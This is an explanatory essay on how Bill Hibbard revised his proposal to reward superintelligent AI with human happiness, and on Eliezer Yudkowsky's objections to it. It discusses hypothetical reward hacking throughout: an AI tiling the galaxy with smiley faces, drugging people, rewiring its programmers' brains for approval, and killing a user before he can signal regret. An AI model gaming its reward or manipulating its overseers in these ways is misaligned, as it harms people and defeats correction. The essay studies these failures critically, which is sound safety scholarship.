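# How Bill Hibbard revised his human-happiness proposal for safe AI, 2008 to 2014

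## Who was Bill Hibbard, and what did he first propose?

Bill Hibbard is a retired computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin-Madison who spent most of his career writing software that displays weather data. Around 2000 he began working on how to prevent superhumanly intelligent machines from harming people. His first proposal, in 2001, was to make human happiness the machines' reward. Between 2008 and 2014 he replaced that proposal with a series of mathematical designs for an agent, meaning any system that observes the world and acts on it. The later agents evaluate outcomes using a learned model of the world. Hibbard wanted an agent that would gain nothing by falsifying its own observations or by altering the people who judge it.

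In *My Career at SSEC*, Hibbard (2006) recounts how he came to the subject. He entered the University of Wisconsin in 1966 and excelled at mathematics, left Princeton's graduate program before the end of his first semester, and took a master's degree in computer science back in Madison in 1974. In 1978 he joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) as a programmer on McIDAS, its system for handling weather satellite images. For fun he wrote a program on McIDAS that played the board game Othello and used machine learning to adjust how it scored positions, and no one at the center could beat it. He is best known for two later systems, Vis5D, which turns the output of weather models into interactive three-dimensional animations, and VisAD, which extends the approach to other kinds of data and was the subject of his 1995 doctorate. He retired with emeritus status in July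 2004, at 56, and wrote all the papers that revise his proposal after that.

From 1999 to 2004 he also ran VisFiles, a visualization column in *Computer Graphics*. This was the quarterly newsletter of SIGGRAPH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer graphics group. He wrote about one column a year himself and published his proposal in one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who became the proposal's best-known critic, called the venue a peer-reviewed journal in *Magical Categories*, but going by Hibbard's own description, it was closer to an opinion page.

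### The 2001 proposal

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) is a three-page column that condenses Hibbard's book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001). He published the book in 2002 as *Super-Intelligent Machines*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil prompted the column with a keynote speech at the SIGGRAPH 2000 conference, where he predicted intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought that was too optimistic and predicted them within about 100.

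He expected such machines to develop on internet servers, in constant contact with their users. Because the value of a network rises roughly with the square of the number of people on it, he predicted that one or a few very large minds would come to dominate. Such a machine would know billions of people, while a human can know perhaps 200 well. In his 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he warned that a mind able to follow the dealings of billions of people at once could manipulate society in ways that no human would understand.

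Hibbard proposed that engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into a more complex machine as its innate values, which Hibbard calls emotions. Animals have similar built-in values, such as eating and avoiding pain. The complex machine would learn its behavior by trial, with human happiness reinforcing the actions that caused it and unhappiness discouraging them. Investors already used learning programs to forecast the prices of securities, and Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines learn to forecast human happiness in the same way and use the forecasts themselves as emotional values. He also included forecasts of health and wealth.

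This proposal combines two kinds of value that Hibbard's later work separates. One is reward from the happy faces in front of the machine, which depends on what its sensors detect at that moment. The other is the machine's own forecast of happiness, which it has to compute from what it has learned about the world. The second resembles the 2012 designs, though in 2001 the machine would still forecast happiness as its built-in recognizer defined it. Hibbard did not say how the machine should weigh present smiles against forecasts, or either of them against health and wealth.

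Hibbard saw that the choice of quantity could go badly wrong. A machine that maximized average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. His model was instead the love of a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is most needed. The warning is sound, but this model supplies no formula for ranking outcomes, which a machine needs when it must choose between helping one person and helping another. The 2002 paper leaves part of this to human teachers, who would teach the machines how to balance conflicts of interest. Hibbard thought it important that these teachers be sane and well-meaning.

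Hibbard wanted the machine to have no ego and give its own interests no weight, because people could never resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs if they could not follow its thoughts. He would not even let it wish for human company, which might lead it to force itself on people. It could value being with them only when they wanted it there. By 2002 he had noticed that some self-interest would arise anyway, since a machine that wants to serve people better will also want, for example, to make its predictions more accurate. Hibbard judged such derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human interests. That conclusion was too hasty, as a machine could improve its predictions of people's happiness by taking resources they need. Harmful steps of this sort became one of the main problems of his later papers.

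Hibbard thought none of this would happen by itself, because companies would rather build machines that maximize profit and armies would rather build machines that win wars, so he called for legislation. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 for giving up intelligent machines altogether. Hibbard replied that voters would never renounce the prospect of wealth without work, but might well accept a rule that every intelligent machine must love all humans, as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals. The same rule would apply to people who moved their own minds into machines, a possibility the book discusses for a whole part.

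### Why motives and not laws

The familiar alternative was the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his robots in a 1942 story: do not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm; obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and protect your own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that someone has to interpret them. He disliked the idea of an AI acting as "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in its own rules.

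In the 2002 paper, Hibbard argued that such laws would fail whoever interpreted them. If the machines interpreted their own laws, the laws would protect nobody, while human judges would be overwhelmed by the complexity of cases that came from minds much more intelligent than their own. He compared the laws to expert systems, programs that try to produce intelligent behavior from a fixed set of hand-written rules and that fail, in his view, because the world is too complex for any such set. He held that a mind learns intelligent behaviors, including how to judge legal cases, through reinforcement by its values. The values therefore come before the laws, and a designer who wants safety should work on the values. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, part of a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky that December, Hibbard (2002) wrote that safety lies in "controlling the values that reinforce learning".

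This is a good argument against fixed rules, but it gives less support to the motive Hibbard chose. Deciding whether a face is happy also takes judgement, and engineers who train a recognizer once and then hard-wire it fix that judgement in advance, much as a law would. Yudkowsky criticized the proposal on this point, and Hibbard had begun to change the recognizer by 2004.

### Reward, utility and models

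The scheme is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to increase the numerical reward it receives over time. The learner is not told which actions are correct, but gradually favors those that higher rewards tend to follow. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, lists what such a learner needs: a reward, senses, actions, a learning method that includes a simulation of the world, and a rate at which it discounts future rewards.

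The simulation is there because rewards come late. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the mistake on move 12, so the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard thought that brains solve it by simulating events that are not happening, which brings cause and effect close together even when they are far apart in real life. He even identified consciousness with this ability. In his later papers, he uses the term "environment model" for the agent's learned account of how the world produces its observations, including parts of the world it cannot see. For example, a camera records only colored dots, but a good model of those dots includes the person being filmed, who still exists when the camera is off.

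Discounting settles how much a future reward counts now. In the usual form the agent multiplies a reward by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait, and it tries to make this sum as large as it can:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose a machine can offer somebody a treat that adds 10 to the reward now but lowers it by 2 at each of the next 20 steps. With γ = 0.5, the discounted losses add up to about 2, so the total is about +8 and the machine offers the treat. With γ = 0.95, the losses add up to about 24, so the total is about −14 and the machine doesn't offer it. Hibbard asked for discounting that gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction with life, to stop machines from pandering to immediate pleasure.

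A utility function is more general than a reward. It assigns a number to each possible interaction history, written h, which is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent tries to make this number as high as it can. It receives a reward from outside, as part of its observations, but it computes utility itself and can use anything in the history to do so. The simplest utility function returns the latest reward, so every reward-maximizing agent has a utility function, but many utility functions involve no reward.

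Hibbard uses "reinforcement learning" in two senses. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organization, he admitted to using the term informally for any agent that maximizes a discounted sum of future utilities. He added that in his mathematical papers he tries to keep to the standard meaning, in which the environment sends the reward. His later arguments against reinforcement learning are about rewards sent by the environment, and his own agents still maximize a discounted sum.

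### The rats that stimulated their own brains

Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with how it is produced or sensed. The word recalls Olds and Milner's (1954) discovery, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, that electrical stimulation of certain brain areas can act as a reward for rats.

The experimenters found the effect by accident. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir that reprints Olds's own account, describes an electrode that missed its target in a rat's midbrain and ended up in a different nerve pathway. The experimenters gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back to that corner. They then kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. They applied the current when the rat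 was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that spot and stopped there every time, never going on to the food.

Next they let a rat press a lever to deliver the current to itself. Within a few minutes it had learned to press about once every five seconds. When the experimenter switched the current off half an hour later, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The more extreme figures that people often attach to this experiment come from later work. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported one rat that stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Animals with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept going for as long as they physically could, while those with electrodes farther forward in the brain slowed down considerably when they had the lever all day.

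A rat's internal reward normally accompanies things it needs, such as food. The electrode supplied the reward without the food, and the hungry rat followed the reward. The comparison with machines is limited because people implanted the electrode and the rat only learned to use it, whereas an intelligent machine might find or build such a shortcut unaided. Hibbard's 2001 design could allow a shortcut at several points, since its reward depends on human faces and voices, the cameras and microphones that pick them up, and the recognizer that scores them.

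### The papers in order

Most of the dates below come from the list that SSEC keeps for its Machine Intelligence Project. The list omits the 2005 essay, which Hibbard published only online. This report does not cover his papers from 2009 to 2011 on measuring machine intelligence.

- **2001:** *Super-intelligent Machines*, the newsletter column that proposes human happiness as the reward.
- **2002:** *Emotions Versus Laws*, the conference paper on motives and laws.
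- **2002:** *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the book.
- **2004:** *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a symposium paper in which the machine keeps relearning how to recognize happiness.
- **July 2005:** *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, the online essay on long-term satisfaction and democratic control.
- **2008:** *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, a journal article and the starting point of the later revision.
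- **2012:** *Model-based Utility Functions*, a journal article that computes utility from a learned environment model.
- **2012:** *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a conference paper that separates learning a model from acting on it.
- **2012:** *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, a paper at the same conference on simulating what an AI design would lead to.
- **2014:** *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, a conference paper on agents that learn to predict their own future values.
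- **November 2014:** *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book draft that gathers the designs together.
- **January 2015:** *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, a workshop paper on agents that might alter the people who judge them.

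## What was the main objection to rewarding an AI for human happiness?

The main objection was that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness would produce those signs in ways nobody wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about it in May 2003 and June 2006 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky then published his case in a 2008 book chapter, in the post *Magical Categories* the same year, and in a 2011 paper on complex values. He argued that designers may choose the wrong thing to reward, and that even if they choose well, a machine that learns from examples what to reward may learn something else.

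### Drugs and mannequins

In a message of 29 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted in his answer, Yudkowsky considered a machine that values happiness as expressed in people's faces, voices and body language. He thought that "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people blissful, or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy this criterion. The machine would seem to work while it lacked the power to replace people or expected to lose if it tried, so testing it while it was weak would not reveal the problem.

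Hibbard answered that no intelligent mind would behave like this, because intelligence depends on simulating the world to predict the long-term effects of actions. Such a mind would learn to connect happiness with a loving family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles and later values much more about her. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

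This deals with the problem of drugs that ruin people's lives later, since a machine that plans far ahead would count the later misery, but not with the problem of the mannequins or a drug that keeps people smiling for good. If these earn high scores, a better model of the world only helps the machine predict this. Hibbard's example of his wife also works against him. Someone who valued only the sound would be content with the recording, but Hibbard wouldn't be, because he cares about his wife and treats the sound as evidence of how she is.

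Hibbard argued that the same objection applies to any definition of value in terms of things a machine can observe. He thought the Singularity Institute's guidelines avoided it only by leaving their highest goal undefined, so that designers could interpret it however they liked. That is a fair criticism of the guidelines, but it gives no reason to think that human happiness is a safe choice. Yudkowsky also wrote that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would bring safety by eliminating intelligence.

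### The smiley-face argument

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers expect. He imagined engineers training a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. He asked whether the network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling person, and whether a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into it would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces."

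Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had singled him out because the editors wanted quotes from specific people and Hibbard had put the idea in print. Yudkowsky would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal but uncomputable reward-maximizing agent, as his example because it was rigorous enough that Hutter couldn't dodge criticism by appealing to some unstated algorithm. But AIXI would have taken too much space to introduce.

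The argument is that the problem appears only once the machine becomes powerful. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well, and nobody has reason to teach it that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile. Later it becomes able to build things molecule by molecule. If its recognizer accepts smiley faces, it makes as many as it can, because they are far easier to make than happy people. People would frown at this, but the vast number of smiley faces would outweigh their frowns.

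In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show that a learner can fit its examples and still learn the wrong thing. In his version, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photos without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photos came from cloudy days and the forest photos from sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

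Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source for the tank story, and it probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects many contradictory versions. In some the network detects the weather, and in others it detects the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed. The story most likely began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. Branwen accepts that networks pick up accidental features of their training data, but thinks the story exaggerates the risk. He also corrects a similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

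### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the story, as his exchange with Hibbard showed. On 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming a poor implementation that couldn't make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

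Yudkowsky replied a week later that the machine would have no trouble telling a smiley face from a person. Any program can tell two pictures apart by checking whether the files are identical. Classifying them is a different task, because the program has to decide which of the things it can tell apart belong together. Pictures don't come labeled with their class, so this information has to come from somewhere else.

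Yudkowsky's example uses two sets of items. The machine trains on the first, in which people have labeled every item plus or minus. After becoming a superintelligence, it encounters the second, which has no labels. He listed two ways of classifying the new items, which amount to the two rules in this table.

| Items | In the training set? | Rule A: smiling human faces | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
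|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | yes | plus | plus |
| 6 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 1 car | yes | minus | minus |
| 2 new human smiles | no | plus | plus |
| 3 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 3 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | no | minus | minus |
| 3 smiley faces | no | minus | plus |

Both rules fit every label in the training set and differ only on the smiley faces, which were not in it. If any rule is allowed, all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways of labeling the 18 new items fit the training set equally well. The training data alone therefore don't determine that Rule A, the one the designers want, is the right rule.

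*Magical Categories* makes the same point about images. If there are N possible images, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Each labeled image eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, so 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ are left after k labeled images. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so N is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and an enormous number of possibilities remain even after a million labeled photos. Which one the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Many learners favor simple rules, but the simplest rule that fits may not be the one the designers had in mind.

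The 2006 training set also fits a rule that Yudkowsky didn't list, "any human face", because it contains no unhappy people. A machine that learned this rule would count miserable faces as happy ones. In the 2008 version he replaced the dogs with frowning people, which excludes this rule but doesn't solve the problem of smiley faces. The change could even make that problem worse, since the mouth is much of what separates a smile from a frown.

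Yudkowsky concluded that computing power can't solve the problem, and that a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks. The counting argument supports only part of this. It proves that no learner can determine the rule from the examples alone, but whether a capable learner with plenty of varied data will choose a rule like B depends on its inductive bias.

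### Is the scenario contradictory?

Hibbard's best-known reply, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), is that the AI in this scenario would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that engineers can train even simple neural networks to make this distinction, and that Yudkowsky must have known it.

In the 2001 design, however, the recognizer and the superintelligence are separate parts. The superintelligence could distinguish a smiley face from a person while the recognizer it inherited still rewarded it for making smiley faces. In Yudkowsky's words, "The AI *is* the code." It doesn't review the code and reject it when the code does the wrong thing.

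Hibbard was right that engineers could deal with this particular case by including smiley faces among the negative examples. Yudkowsky answers this in a 2011 paper, in a passage that Loosemore (2014) quotes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The recognizer would have to exclude every molecular smiley face that the AI could engineer, and even a million training cases don't guarantee this if none of them is a molecular smiley face. This argument is stronger than the original one because the recognizer would have to be right about objects that a superintelligence had designed to score highly, not just the things people would ordinarily show it.

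The objection that the AI is given the wrong reward would hold even if it recognized smiles perfectly. *Magical Categories* argues that even if Hibbard taught the AI exactly which facial expressions he would call smiles, the AI, once powerful enough, would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

Yudkowsky also suggested why the scenario struck Hibbard as stupid. He thought people call an outcome stupid when it is far from what they want, and then mistake this for a fact about intelligence. In the chapter draft (Yudkowsky, 2006), he compares this to the mistake behind old science fiction magazine covers that showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and never asked whether a giant insect would. Even if the insect could re-engineer itself to like soft skin, it would have no reason to want that if it liked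 hard shells.

Hibbard had made a suggestion of this kind in June. He wrote that a superintelligence with a hard-wired recognizer might understand that people would be happier if they could evolve into other physical forms, and might modify itself so that it still recognized them as human. But if the old recognizer doesn't count the changed people as human, a future full of them scores badly, so the machine would do better to keep people as they are.

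### Does it matter which algorithm the machine uses?

Hibbard also complained that he had never proposed the algorithm Yudkowsky refuted. On 15 June he wrote that reinforcement learning is a statement of a problem, which many kinds of algorithm can solve. His examples were evolution, in which survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations, and the scientific method, in which successful predictions reinforce theories. He believed that human brains also work this way, using complex algorithms that nobody yet knows. He had never claimed that the neural networks of the tank story were enough for intelligence. By "supervised" learning he meant only that the reinforcement comes from outside trainers.

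Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to choose between two claims, that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence or that it can produce intelligence but must fail to make it friendly. Yudkowsky answered that he did think reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence, but that his chapter was about friendliness. Hibbard replied that an unintelligent machine is no threat, so if Yudkowsky was right about intelligence, there was no need to ask whether the machine would be friendly.

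Hibbard was right that the failure of one network, real or legendary, is little evidence about other algorithms. But the counting argument applies to every algorithm that learns categories from examples, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Hibbard hadn't shown him one that avoids the problem. Without knowing the algorithm, nobody can know its inductive bias or predict which rule it will learn. Defining reinforcement learning so broadly protects the proposal from refutation but leaves the machine's behavior mostly unspecified. Yudkowsky remarked that he could equally well claim that friendly AI needs only a computer program, and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

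### Would it learn what people agree on?

Hibbard's most promising reply was that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with their classifications. He argued that people agree about most classifications, or they wouldn't understand each other, and that they agree almost unanimously about what is human. He granted that some cases are ambiguous, but a molecular smiley face isn't one of them. Two years earlier, he had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning to agree with people's classifications.

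Unlike the other two, the reply names a source for the extra information that classification requires. It also led the two men to agree on a point of terminology. Hibbard had asked for a fairer scenario, with an AI that recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, counts the dead as having the lowest possible happiness so that it has no motive to kill the unhappy, and models what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky said that "recognize as accurately" made it sound as if the right answer were in the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed that this was better. Yudkowsky didn't change his view of the scenario itself, and compared Hibbard's refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

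The machine now has to recognize agreement, and it could get this wrong. Yudkowsky imagined it building tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", and in *Magical Categories* he imagined it copying things that resemble programmers and call hydrogen atoms happy. Hibbard's 2004 design is particularly vulnerable to this because it counts the agreement of the people the machine currently recognizes as human. If the machine is wrong about who is human, it will also be wrong about whose corrections to accept.

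A machine can also avoid disapproval without earning approval. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a wish-granting device has a button for users to press when they regret a wish, and the device steers toward futures in which nobody presses it. A burning beam falls and kills the user as he reaches for the button. A machine that seeks people's agreement needs some protection against solutions like this, and the 2006 emails don't describe any.

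In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky raised a further problem with consensus, using the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine how to judge her case, since nobody then was on life support and the considerations that matter never influenced the labels. This is a good argument about new moral questions, which superintelligence would produce in large numbers. It is weaker for the smiley faces, because people would agree about those immediately if asked.

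### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Several readers of *Magical Categories* sided partly with Hibbard. One called the smiley faces among the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen, and suggested the example of an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply instead. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in the comments that happy faces are too shallow a goal. But he argued that intelligence requires being able to form deep and reliable abstractions. He thought a superintelligence might cover the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had mistaken faces for happy people.

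Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), later replied in the same comments that an AI might be able to design more intelligent successors before it could understand human values. By the time a successor understood those values, it would already have other goals and no reason to change them.

Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York, gave Hibbard his fullest defence. He found the charge of contradiction quite reasonable and proposed "checking code" that compares the AI's motives with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this idea in 2011 and warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must consult people before acting would rewire them before asking. His question is a good one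 if the programmers manage to make asking first a fixed requirement. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI that treats satisfaction as a quantity to maximize, and for that AI rewiring may well score best.

Loosemore's larger argument is that an intelligent AI would know that its data, concepts and reasoning could all be wrong. If its programmers objected to its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip, it could continue only by treating its own conclusions as infallible, which would contradict what it knows. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and blamed it on AI designs that use explicit logical statements and calculated utilities. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints jointly determine each decision, so no single faulty goal can control it. He counted the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples of such systems, and found no working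 examples of the logical kind. He also predicted that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to be safe.

The argument works if the AI believes that people want the drip, because their protests are then evidence that it is wrong. But an AI that values smiles isn't predicting what people want, so their protests don't reveal a mistake. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, relates this to David Hume's observation that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is. An agent's utility function contains information that its model of the world doesn't supply, and an equally intelligent agent could rank the same outcomes in the opposite order. Loosemore's defence therefore helps only if the designers have already given the AI the goal of doing what they intended, which Hibbard's 2001 proposal didn't do. The example of seven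 billion people also shows little about machines, since those people all inherited their motives from human evolution.

### Does deep learning weaken the objection?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, has since become very good at learning human concepts. Barnett (2023) discusses the implications in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 usually did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, giving people a function they can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and caring about making good outcomes happen. He claims that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, at about the level of an average person, but says this doesn't show that it cared about good outcomes.

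According to him, MIRI's side replies that the argument was always about getting an AI to care. *Magical Categories* doesn't support this, since it describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully specify. It also ridicules the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search, later learned from its own games to play chess better than any human. But in the passage about copying faces, Yudkowsky assumes that the AI has learned the concept of a smile perfectly and still describes a disaster. He made both claims in 2008, and the success of deep learning counts mainly against the one about communication.

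It also weakens Bensinger's argument about timing. He expected an AI's goals to be settled before it could understand human values, but GPT-4 had learned a great deal about them while people could still retrain it or switch it off. Barnett quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such command of language so early. Hibbard's prediction that machines would learn to classify within the human consensus looks much better than it did in 2006. Still, GPT-4 is far more complex than the "relatively simple machines" in his 2001 proposal for a recognizer.

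Hibbard did say how the AI's concept of human happiness would become a motive, since the recognizer's output is the reward. But rewarding a learner for something may not make it value that thing. MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to abhor contraceptives. Hibbard himself had used evolution as an example of reinforcement learning.

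Barnett later restated his case in terms of behavior. He recalls that around 2015 many people in AI safety expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models generally carry out instructions as their users intend. This is good evidence about how language models handle ordinary requests. But a superintelligence in Hibbard's design would search for whatever scores highest on its recognizer, and good answers to ordinary ethical questions don't show whether a learned concept of happiness would remain accurate under that search.

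## What had Hibbard given up by 2008, and what did he keep?

By 2008 Hibbard had given up one part of the 2001 proposal, the recognizer of happiness that engineers would train once and then hard-wire into the machine. He kept reinforcement learning, with human happiness as the reward, and added rules about what counts as happiness and how to combine the happiness of many people. He wrote these rules in prose. His first mathematical paper about agents appeared in March 2008, but he kept the mathematics separate from his safety proposals for another four years.

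### The 2004 design

Hibbard changed the recognizer in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), a three-page symposium paper. He described a brain as a collection of learning processes that share information, each with its own inputs, outputs and reward. Some earn reward for correctly predicting what the senses will pick up next. As they learn, they build a model of the world that other processes use for planning.

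For safety, Hibbard proposed two sets of processes. The recognition processes learn to identify people and tell whether they are happy, and are rewarded by agreement from the people they currently identify. The behavior processes learn how to act in the world, and are rewarded by human happiness as the recognition processes currently define it. Hibbard compared this to the way people care about others' reactions and keep learning to read them.

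His reason was that the world would change, especially once intelligent machines were changing it. Suppose engineers train a recognizer on ordinary faces, and people later move their minds into machines, as Hibbard expected. A fixed recognizer would classify these people as objects, so the machine would ignore their happiness. In the 2004 design, their friends could tell the machine that they are still people, and from then on their own answers would count too.

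The two sets of processes can also affect each other in a way Hibbard didn't discuss. The behavior processes earn more reward when the recognition processes count more people as happy, so they could gain by persuading the public that sedation is a form of happiness. The recognition processes would then learn this from what people tell them. Whether a machine would do this depends on whether it considers future changes in its recognizer when it plans, which Hibbard left open.

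### What he repudiated in 2006

In a message to his critics on 7 June 2006, during the argument over Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard repudiated the statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. He asked Yudkowsky to cite the 2004 paper, which he said contained nothing he repudiated "yet". He still believed that reinforcement learning was critical to achieving intelligence with a feasible amount of computing, and that "collective long-term human happiness should be the basic reinforcement value".

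Hibbard conceded very little to Yudkowsky. He wasn't sure that a hard-wired recognizer was bound to fail, since a superintelligence might replace it with a better one. But if he was relying on such a replacement, he reasoned, he might as well design the relearning in from the start. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs and suggested that Hibbard call the old one a terrible idea. On 15 June, Hibbard replied only that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly machine, and that no one could prove a machine would stay friendly forever. He would intervene if somebody wanted to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, but he saw no chance of that.

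Yudkowsky's mannequin objection could have had some influence on the new design, since he raised it in 2003, a year earlier. In his 2005 essay, Hibbard mentioned online critics who expected machines to make huge numbers of smiling dolls. He called it absurd to think that people would recognize happiness better than a superintelligence, but added that machines must constantly relearn any classification their values depend on. So he used relearning to answer the objection, although he never said the objection was why he adopted relearning.

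In the 7 June message he also asked that anyone who wanted to refute him with an example assume a stronger machine, one that meets six conditions:

1. It recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change, for example by becoming superintelligent themselves.
2. It counts people after death as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill the unhappy.
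3. It combines the happiness of many people in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to increase or reduce their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It develops models of all people and of what makes each of them happy in the long term.
6. It develops models of how people interact and how this affects each person's happiness.

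Yudkowsky's main objection was that the machine might not classify happiness as people do, and a critic who accepts the list has given that objection up. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, thought the scenario failed even so. In an exchange quoted in Hibbard's message of 8 June, Powell suggested that the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed to his 2005 essay, which asks for long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell replied that permanent pleasure would be life satisfaction, or that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't consider somebody satisfied with life just because their pleasure centers were always on. He said people look for physical and social activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine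 would judge this as they do.

Hibbard also asked why the machine would do something that Powell could see people wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cares what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. He was open to the idea that a superintelligence might also need other motives.

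Hibbard's answer works against the crude version of the objection, because people with electrodes in their pleasure centers would probably stop working and talking to their friends. It doesn't work against a machine that makes people content with whatever happens to them but keeps them active and sociable, because they would still show every sign of satisfaction on his list.

### A social contract for powerful minds

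Hibbard presented the next version in a talk in May 2007 and published it the following January as *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008). He argued that present laws and morals assume that people have roughly equal intelligence, similar motives and limited lives, and that new technology would make all three assumptions false. Some people already had nearly a million times the average wealth. If they could buy intelligence in proportion and live indefinitely, he thought, they would eventually own and rule the world.

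He therefore proposed a bargain in which any mind that wants significantly more than normal human intelligence must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The rule covers enhanced humans as well as machines. He still wanted regulation, as a middle course between a ban and the complete freedom to experiment that nobody would allow with nuclear weapons. In his slides for a talk on the paper, he reduced the details to five requirements, most of which he had already published in 2004 or 2005.

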